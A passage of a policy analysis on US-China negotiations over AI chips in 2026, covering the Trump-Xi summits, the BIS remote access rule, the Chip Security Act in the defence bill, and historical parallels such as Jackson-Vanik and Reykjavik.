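Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the autumn they were discussing AI at the same meetings as tariffs and rare earths, although no published commitment of theirs is known to cover AI chips or features on them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued the remote access rule, which requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. China said the rule departed from the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended part of the truce.

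### Beijing and Washington

The Beijing summit was mainly about trade. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the presidents created a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment to discuss investment. China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year until 2028, on top of the soybeans it had promised after Busan. The fact sheet does not mention AI, chips, verification or hardware.

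The two governments limited the Board of Trade, their new channel for tariff cuts, to non-sensitive goods, which kept export controls out of it. AI chips would almost certainly count as sensitive, so negotiators would need another channel to offer a tariff cut in exchange for location checks on chips.

Rare earths stayed on the agenda because the United States was still short of them. After Busan, the White House had written that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. After Beijing, it wrote only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on the sale of processing equipment. In September it wrote that the two countries were still working on the problem. For American negotiators, securing these supplies therefore remained a more urgent use of tariff concessions than bargaining for chip features.

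Disputes over chips continued between the summits. On 4 June, MOFCOM protested against a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry and urged Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Its reported remarks included no threat of countermeasures, and Xi's visit to Washington went ahead.

At the Washington summit on 24 September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear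 which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

Neither arrangement needs any function on a chip, because each government can decide what to disclose. If a later agreement limited certain kinds of AI training, however, each side would want evidence of what the other's data centres were doing. The dialogue would be a natural place to raise chip features, but neither government is known to have done so.

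The Board of Trade recommended lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, lists American farm goods, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese small appliances, toys and decorations. China also planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028.

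The governments extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and formalised the extension on 9 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would give them "more time to see what we can do" on the economy, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling behind on other farm goods, and US officials also complained about rare-earth deliveries. The short extension meant Washington could threaten sooner not to renew the truce if deliveries stayed low, and China could make the same threat over anything it disliked.

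Berkowitz reports that Bessent, who also led the trade talks, worked on the AI incident channel in the meetings before the summit. Having the same negotiator makes it easier to trade concessions between the two subjects, but it is weak evidence that the governments linked them, because neither is known to have made the AI dialogue depend on tariffs or minerals.

### Shenzhen

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not specify what these are. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it.

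China's official account is similarly general about AI. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a report in Russian, says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a relationship of "strategic stability". Such a plan might one day include verification, since guardrails are worth little if neither side can check them, but the reported terms include no way to do so.

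BigGo Finance also mentions about $60 billion in tariff reductions, which is probably the same package reported in September. Open Magazine's *US, China Agree on Tariff Recommendations for $60 Billion in Goods* (2026) reached that total in September by adding the $30 billion of goods in each direction. Both figures are the value of the goods affected, so the tariff saving would be much smaller.

The leaders also agreed to maintain the truce until January. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The newest of those disputes was over a rule that took effect the day they met.

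### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip could stay in Malaysia, for example, while a customer in Beijing sent instructions and received results.

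BIS narrowed that exception on 16 November with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers headquartered in Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and it includes all these companies' foreign subsidiaries, such as a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore.

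"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also used in its H200 rule. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out as follows:

- one H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

That would fill about 95 eight-chip servers. It is less than 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster that O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of what a leading developer uses. An H200 has the same score as an H100, so the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in the summer would be about 13 times the threshold if they were in a data centre abroad.

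The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. Suppose a cloud company rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in each of two linked data centres. Neither site exceeds the limit alone, but together they provide about 12.7 million units and need a licence. If the sites were not linked, the company would not need one. Its customers could then run finished models at both sites, but would find it hard to train one large model across them. The limit is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference.

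The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre operator buys chips for local customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, it may need a licence even though the original purchase was lawful.

BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would divert chips to China. There is an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting.

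Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS can't remove chips from a data centre in Johor, but it can threaten to stop the operator from buying more. That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

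All of these provisions concern access to chips. A location check could help enforce the requirement for the five countries, because it can show whether a chip in Malaysia has moved to China. It would not help much with remote access. If Chinese engineers in Beijing were using a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly place the chip in Malaysia. Attestation could show how much work a chip had done, but identifying the customer would still depend mostly on the operator's records.

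### Why Washington acted before the summit

The rule was long awaited, according to Wiley Rein, so its basic purpose predates the events of that month, but those events help explain its timing. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that calls for tighter controls had grown stronger after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and press reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

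The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. It is unusual for an agency to say this in a press release about its own regulation. BIS may have wanted to show that the rule had wide support, or to avoid responsibility for it.

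The rule's timing is hard to blame on poor coordination between agencies, which could explain the timing of some of the May 2025 controls. Bessent, the negotiator responsible for the truce, headed the Treasury, which wrote the rule. The Treasury presumably knew that the rule would come out just before the summit and either thought the truce could survive it or considered the rule worth the risk.

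In February, Washington had reportedly shelved several technology restrictions before a planned summit. Its decision to issue a major one in November suggests that domestic pressure had grown, that officials worried less about Chinese retaliation, or both. The November rule also weakens the argument that the truce would necessarily keep Washington from requiring location checks on exported chips.

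The United States could still trade the rule for Chinese concessions. BIS could raise the threshold after the comment period, approve licences generously or suspend the rule, much as it withdrew the software letters after London. No US official is known to have offered any of this to China, and the administration did not suspend the rule at Shenzhen.

### China's response

China first responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM said the same day that the US practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes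 US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

No known published term of the truce forbids new US chip controls. MOFCOM was probably appealing to the spirit of the agreements, as Chinese officials had done after the Ascend guidance of May 2025. This publicly linked the chip rule to the truce and gave MOFCOM a justification for ending its own suspensions.

Beijing soon had an easy way to retaliate. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to chip controls under President Biden, then suspended the ban until 27 November, eight days after the remote access rule took effect. MOFCOM had only to let the suspension expire. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so the threat was serious.

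Instead, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a promise from the May summit. The Straits Times found no evidence that the two moves were connected.

The sequence resembles the earlier theoretical case in which one government breaks a chip deal and the other protests but keeps a valuable trade deal. It is a stronger example in one way, because Beijing had a much smaller punishment available than ending the truce. It could have brought back the minerals ban and left the tariff suspensions alone. This still risked escalation, because the United States might have responded by restoring the affiliates rule.

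### Why Beijing held back

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the Straits Times that China was compartmentalising, keeping the truce alive while preventing the AI dispute from spreading, but that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next US chip restriction goes further. If he is right, the separation is only partial, because China is tolerating this restriction while reserving the right to use minerals or tariffs against a more damaging one. China's official statements support this reading, since MOFCOM would have had no reason to invoke the leaders' consensus if it regarded chips and trade as separate subjects.

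Another explanation is that Beijing wants to see how the rule works before deciding how to respond. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that China was "having some patience" and that its response would depend on the effect on Chinese companies. Zhou also said that different US agencies have "different practices", but this is a weak reason for patience because the Treasury wrote the rule.

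The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The rule threatens both sources, but its effect could be small if BIS grants licences for much of the rented capacity or has trouble finding out who the customers are. The rule also has mixed effects on Beijing's own plans. Chinese officials had required companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, which the rule makes harder, but it also gives those companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

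The Communist Party's 2027 leadership congress may also matter. Xi is expected to win a fourth term there, and the Straits Times suggests that he wants stable relations with the United States until then. Trump's lobbying of Nvidia to bring Huang back may have helped as well. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called the lobbying "very reassuring" to China because Huang favours chip sales there. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message.

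In 2025, the United States introduced the affiliates rule during a truce and shortly before a presidential meeting, and ten days later China announced its widest rare-earth controls. The circumstances were similar in November 2026, but China extended a concession five days after the new rule took effect. A settled policy of compartmentalisation could explain the different response only if Beijing adopted it after the 2025 dispute. The approaching congress could also explain it, as could the narrower scope of the new rule, which affects large users of AI chips, while the affiliates rule affected thousands of companies in many industries.

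Beijing seems most likely to have held back because it wanted to see the rule's effects first, which fits both the warning and the extension. The calendar probably made waiting more attractive. Strict compartmentalisation is the least convincing explanation. However, the evidence covers only the first days after the rule, and Beijing had good reason to call its restraint temporary whatever it intended.

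The AI discussions also continued, which is encouraging for chip governance. The presidents talked about guardrails three days after Washington had tightened access to chips, so cooperation on AI risks did not depend on a settlement over access. But talks require little of either side, and Beijing might be much less willing to keep a location check running on Huawei's chips while the United States was cutting off Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

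### The January deadline

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida. Several other decisions follow within weeks.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Expected end of a US investigation into manufacturing overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs on Chinese goods |
| 10 January 2027 | End of the tariff suspensions and of the pauses on the affiliates rule, China's October 2025 controls and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
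| 19 January 2027 | End of public comments on the remote access rule |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing data centres to get licences |

China extended the minerals pause only to 10 January, bringing the one deadline that had been slightly apart into line with the others. A dispute over any part of the truce can now affect the renewal of all of it. The tariff investigation could cause such a dispute, although people familiar with the plans told the Straits Times that new tariffs would not push overall rates above the agreed levels. Xi also warned in Shenzhen that the United States had to handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations.

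The truce expires more than five weeks before the deadline for existing data centres. If Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, it will have to decide on renewal before it has much evidence. Another short extension would give it more time and keep the threat of retaliation available. A long, unconditional renewal would be better evidence that chip controls are being handled separately from the truce, especially if Washington had begun refusing licences. If Beijing demanded changes to the rule as a condition of renewal, chip access would again be part of the bargain, as it was with the affiliates rule in Busan.

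## The Chip Security Act: writing chip features into US law

The affiliates rule and the remote access rule came from the executive branch, which can suspend or rewrite them as part of a deal with China. The Chip Security Act would put a related requirement into statute: the Commerce Department would have to ensure that exported AI chips come with some means of detecting whether they have been smuggled to countries such as China. In December 2026 congressional leaders included chip-tracking provisions in the annual defence bill. If it becomes law, a president could no longer drop the requirement by withdrawing a rule, though drafts of the bill gave the Commerce Department a lot of discretion.

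### The choice of mechanism

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version the same month. Besides catching smugglers, the House text (Office of Representative Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) had a second aim, which was for better detection to allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The sponsors were therefore already linking chip access to chip features, though for partner countries rather than for China.

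The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), it had gained urgency a week earlier, when a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In June Huizenga proposed adding a revised version to the defence bill. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lists several acceptable mechanisms:

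- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, provided an American company keeps continuous control of them
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chips.

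The "attestations" in the bill are company statements made by a person, not a chip, and like audits, they add no function to the hardware or firmware. Commerce chooses among the mechanisms and can set different ones for different regions and companies, so it could carry out the law without adding a new feature to any chip.

That may well happen, given the administration's objections to on-chip tracking and Sacks's preference for physical audits. Audits can be weak evidence because, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, "periodic" inspections need not be random, and a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection does not require any.

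### Later deadlines and softer duties

Rehman also compared the committee's version with the May 2025 bill and found that most of the deadlines had doubled. The table adds the June amendment's terms, with dates calculated on the assumption that Trump signs the bill on 20 December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposes a rule | – | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
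| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines.

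The wording also became weaker between March and June. The committee's March version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment makes Commerce require them only as far as its earlier report to Congress recommends, so a department that disliked the law could recommend, and then require, very little. The March version also required companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" this requirement but doesn't have to.

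### Whether location checks are ready

Supporters of the bill argue that the technology already exists. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by Transformer, reports that timed location checks have worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that Nvidia agrees it can verify location in software. The group is describing an opponent's position, so its claim needs some caution, but Nvidia is also developing its own version of location verification.

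The more serious dispute is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that, because companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in government or military systems, or even disable them. The fear of disabled chips had some basis in the 2025 Senate bill, which called for two departments to study methods to "modify the functionality" of certain chips. China's internet regulator raised a similar fear when it questioned Nvidia in July 2025.

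The June amendment does not mention modifying chips. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside an approved area), or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, which slightly overstates the clause. The clause limits only what this law requires and leaves Commerce's other powers alone, which would matter to a Chinese buyer worried about a future shut-off.

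Leaving the hardware unchanged makes the requirement cheaper and quicker to meet. But someone with the chip in a laboratory can more easily defeat a check that depends only on firmware, as Petrie conceded about usage licences. The bill would probably work better against careless smugglers than against a government.

### Into the defence bill

Two other bills advanced alongside the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales, and would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of essential chipmaking equipment to China and press US allies to do the same.

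In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that all three bills would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott agreed on 3 December.

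House Republicans published the compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial site, gives its main chip provisions:

- more power for Congress to review exports of advanced chips
- a duty on companies to track chips closely, to prevent smuggling
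- an 18-month ban on exports of Blackwell chips
- the MATCH Act's measures on chipmaking equipment
- licences for remote access to AI chips, which BIS had begun to require in November.

*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes another provision, which limits shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. BIS set a similar limit in its January rule on the H200, and Congress would now be writing it into law.

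These summaries describe the tracking duty only in general terms. The June amendment is a better guide to how it might work, but negotiators may have changed the deadlines or exceptions since then.

CFi.CN reported on 9 December that a vote could come that week. The White House had opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January, according to Roll Call (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution nevertheless expects Trump to sign the package because he wants its military spending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes West as saying that Trump will have to sign "almost anything that is part of that defense bill". Trump can veto the bill, but he can't accept the spending and reject the chip rules. This is issue linkage within one country, and it resembles the Uruguay Round, in which Japan had to accept farm concessions or lose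 the industrial ones.

### When a negotiator cannot concede

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each also needs enough support at home to carry out the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win that support a government's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap, so smaller win-sets make failure more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set can get better terms by truthfully explaining that nothing else would pass at home.

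Putnam took this last point from Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. If a buyer can prove he can't pay more than $100, a seller who would accept $100 has no reason to hold out for $120. This works only if the seller knows about the limit and believes the buyer can't escape it. If the seller needs $110, there is no sale, and both may be worse off.

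A law on chip features could have either effect. In the earlier magnet example, which used invented values, a steady supply of magnets is worth 6 to the United States and costs China 1, while a tariff cut costs the United States 2 and is worth 4 to China. Suppose China also wants Washington to drop location checks on US chips sold to China, which would cost the United States 1 and be worth 2 to China.

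| What the United States gives for magnets | United States | China | Possible if the law requires the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No location checks | +5 | +1 | No |
| Tariff cut | +4 | +3 | Yes |
| Both | +3 | +5 | No |

Without the law, the American negotiator would prefer to give up the checks, and the Chinese negotiator would hold out for both concessions. With the law, the American negotiator can offer only the tariff cut. The United States gains 1 from the law if China would otherwise have won both concessions, but loses 1 if China would have settled for the checks alone. If the United States could not offer the tariff cut either, there would be no deal, and the United States would go without magnets.

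The checks stay in place in every case. For someone who cares mainly about preventing smuggling, that protection may matter more than a slightly better trade deal. A feature required only by BIS could easily have been given up in trade talks, as the software letters and the affiliates rule were.

### How tightly the law would bind

The June amendment sets no end date for the basic requirement, but it includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend any part of the law after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Commerce would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips without such mechanisms. At least 30 days before using the waiver, Commerce would have to send Congress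 a detailed quantitative justification.

A tariff cut or a shipment of magnets would not meet any of these conditions. But officials could grant a waiver for trade reasons and justify it by citing competition from Huawei, which they also cited in defence of the H20 and H200 sales. The amendment requires only notice, so Congress would need to pass another law to stop the waiver. A lawsuit would also be difficult because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 export-control law that exempts such decisions from most court review.

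The choice of mechanism would be an easier concession because it needs no waiver. For example, Commerce could require location checks on chips sent to Malaysia but accept audits for chips sold to Tencent. It must also explain how its rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and allow flexibility where those laws require it. Beijing cited such laws when it summoned Nvidia, and could ask for softer treatment on those grounds.

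For chips sold lawfully to China, however, the alternatives to a location check are not very practical. American auditors would need Beijing's consent to enter a data centre, and an American company would rarely keep continuous control of chips it had sold to Tencent. Location checks fit these sales best, but Beijing has objected to them more than to any other method. They might also add little, because a location check could not show whether Tencent had lent its chips to a military laboratory in the same city.

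American negotiators would therefore keep some freedom over chip features. By Schelling's reasoning, that freedom weakens their bargaining position, because they could not honestly tell Beijing that the law prevented them from conceding, and Chinese officials can read the waiver themselves. The law would still give the feature some protection, because the waiver conditions and notice period would make a concession slower and more public than withdrawing a letter to Synopsys.

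The limits on chip access look firmer. The 50% limit would cap the number of H200s Trump could offer China, though this would weaken his negotiating position little because Beijing has admitted far fewer than the United States has licensed. The Blackwell ban would stop him from offering the chips he considered discussing before Busan. But if he signed the bill in December 2026, the ban would expire around June 2028 unless Congress extended it, and he could try to offer those chips in the last seven months of his term.

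The MATCH Act could be a larger loss for negotiators, because chipmaking equipment would probably be worth more to Beijing than Nvidia's chips, since it would help China make its own. Brian Mast says in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make advanced chips without these tools. If that is right, access to the tools is one of the few American concessions that might persuade Beijing to accept features on Ascend chips. It is also one of the most dangerous, because China could use the tools to make chips without the features after the deal ended.

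### What the law could change for Chinese chips

The Chip Security Act would not require location checks on Huawei chips. Its drafters evidently understood this, since the waiver in the June amendment refers to competition from foreign chips "not covered by the requirements". Commerce would have to assess that competition every year. If foreign customers came to prefer chips without tracking, the law would give Huawei an advantage and a reason not to add it.

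Beijing has objected to the American measures from the start. In August 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN warned in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) that the Chip Security Act threatened global supply chains, and said such mechanisms had reportedly already appeared in some American exports. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, but those devices are different from a function built into a chip. Beijing repeated its supply-chain objection in July 2026, when the three bills moved towards inclusion in the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

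The law could still make features on Chinese chips somewhat easier to negotiate. If location checks ran on American chips for a few years without disabling any or exposing customers' data, Beijing would have less reason to treat the checks as a backdoor. Engineers would also know how accurate the checks are, what they cost and how often they fail. Huawei could then build its own version from published methods.

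Washington could also argue that it was asking Huawei only for what it already required of Nvidia. Beijing could fairly reply that the June amendment exempts chips located in the United States, so a location check on Ascend chips in Chinese data centres would be a burden that American data centres do not carry. The amendment also treats China as a "destination of concern", so Chinese officials could reasonably see the mechanism as designed to be used against them. An equal arrangement would cover either the chips each country exports or the chips each uses at home.

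The first of these would give China little in return, since the law would already require some mechanism on American exports. Washington could no longer offer to add location checks to its exported chips in exchange for China doing the same, because China would get those checks whether or not it agreed to anything. Washington could still offer checks on chips inside the United States, but American cloud companies would probably resist them strongly, and Congress has shown no sign of wanting them.

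## Earlier cases: Soviet trade, the 1987 missile treaty and China's suspended talks

In the 1970s Congress also passed a law making Soviet trade terms depend on how freely Soviet citizens, above all Jews, could emigrate, a condition the president could not simply bargain away. Moscow rejected the trade agreement. A decade later the Soviet Union tied cuts in nuclear missiles to limits on American missile defence, then negotiated one group of missiles separately and got a treaty within ten months. More recently, China has suspended talks on climate, military and nuclear matters because of American dealings with Taiwan.

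### Soviet trade and emigration

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. Washington would charge Soviet goods the same tariffs it charged most countries, known as most-favoured-nation status, but only Congress could authorise this. That year the Soviet government had introduced a "diploma tax" on educated people who wanted to emigrate. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union*, the tax was meant to stop graduates from taking their skills abroad.

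Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade bill. It denied ordinary tariff rates and government credits to any country with a state-run economy that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave. Congress therefore created the link between trade and emigration. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger disliked it and preferred to raise emigration privately, but he had to negotiate with Jackson, as the *Preface* to the State Department Office of the Historian's records of the period recounts.

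They reached a compromise in an exchange of letters on 18 October 1974. Kissinger described Soviet assurances that officials would not obstruct emigration, and Jackson named 60,000 visas a year as a benchmark. In return, Congress would let the president waive the ban for an 18-month trial period. Under the procedure set out in a White House paper in the Ford Library, the president had to report that a waiver would substantially promote the amendment's objectives and that he had received assurances about emigration. Either house of Congress could then veto the trade agreement within 90 legislative days.

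Moscow denied having given any assurances. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger on 26 October that his government expected the United States to lift its trade restrictions unconditionally. Kissinger did not disclose the letter when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December. He asked the senators not to change what he called "a satisfactory compromise", according to *Kissinger Appeals to Congress to Keep J/M-V Legislation Intact*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reports that the Soviet government published the letter two weeks later. President Ford signed the trade law on 3 January 1975. On 14 January the US government announced that Moscow would not accept trade on those terms, and the 1972 agreement never took effect.

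Emigration fell at first, then rose and fell sharply over the next fifteen years. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* gives the figures for 1990 and 1991, and the earlier figures are rounded from commonly cited counts.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union |
|---|---|
| 1973 | about 35,000 |
| 1974 | about 21,000 |
| 1975 | about 13,000 |
| 1979 | about 51,000 |
| 1986 | about 900 |
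| 1990 | 213,042 |
| 1991 | 179,720 |

Kissinger blamed Congress for the early fall in emigration. In a speech covered in JTA's *Kissinger*, he said that the attempt to link emigration openly to trade had "deprived us of economic levers and sharply reduced Soviet emigration", and that other industrial countries had supplied the credit and technology instead. The CIA's *Soviet Union Eastern Europe* (1975) offers some early evidence for the last point. Two days after the rejection, it noted a hint from an unofficial Soviet spokesman that British firms might get orders originally meant for American ones.

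The law's defenders blamed a different law, which capped new Export-Import Bank credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million. Jackson said Moscow lost interest in the October compromise only when it became clear that Congress would not approve large credits (JTA's *Jackson Says Soviet Action Will Not Diminish Efforts for Freedom*). More than 100 Soviet Jews made the same argument in a letter described in JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. They had the most to lose if the amendment backfired, so their view deserves some weight. The size of the cap also supports their argument, since it allowed less than 1% of the $40 billion in credits that the Soviet leadership had hoped for at most, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

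Both explanations are plausible, and both may apply. Congress had made the deal politically harder to accept by making the emigration condition public, and had also reduced the reward. Moscow might have accepted the condition in return for $40 billion, or accepted $300 million if there had been no condition.

The law's effect on emigration is harder to judge. Nearly two-thirds of the fall in emigration between 1973 and 1975 came in 1974, before Ford signed the law, although Soviet officials already knew what was in the bill. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* credits the amendment with the later increases, on the grounds that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, in 1978–79 and again in 1989–91. But the Soviet Union didn't get ordinary tariffs in 1979, even though 51,000 people left that year, and by 1990 Gorbachev was loosening controls on much more than emigration. The law may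 have given Moscow a reason to let people leave when relations were good, but in the short run the United States got neither the trade agreement nor higher emigration.

The condition also outlasted its purpose. Congress did not remove Russia from the amendment until 2012, more than twenty years after Soviet Jews became free to leave. When it did, it added sanctions on Russian officials accused of human-rights abuses.

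### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

Intermediate-range missiles based in the Soviet Union could reach Western Europe but not the United States. By the mid-1980s both superpowers had stationed such weapons in or near Europe. They were also negotiating over long-range missiles and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in long-range weapons and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted the United States to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory for ten years. The two leaders nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons. History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* quotes the National Security Archive's conclusion that such a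 deal needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had developed. Reagan refused the limits on SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

The Soviet Union tied every area of arms control into one package. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan calls this "a major step backward" and says the package was aimed at killing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The two governments had already discussed an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles alone, but Gorbachev chose to demand the programme Reagan was least willing to give up. Two days after the summit, National Security Council staff drafted talking points that called SDI "our best hope of a safer world", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

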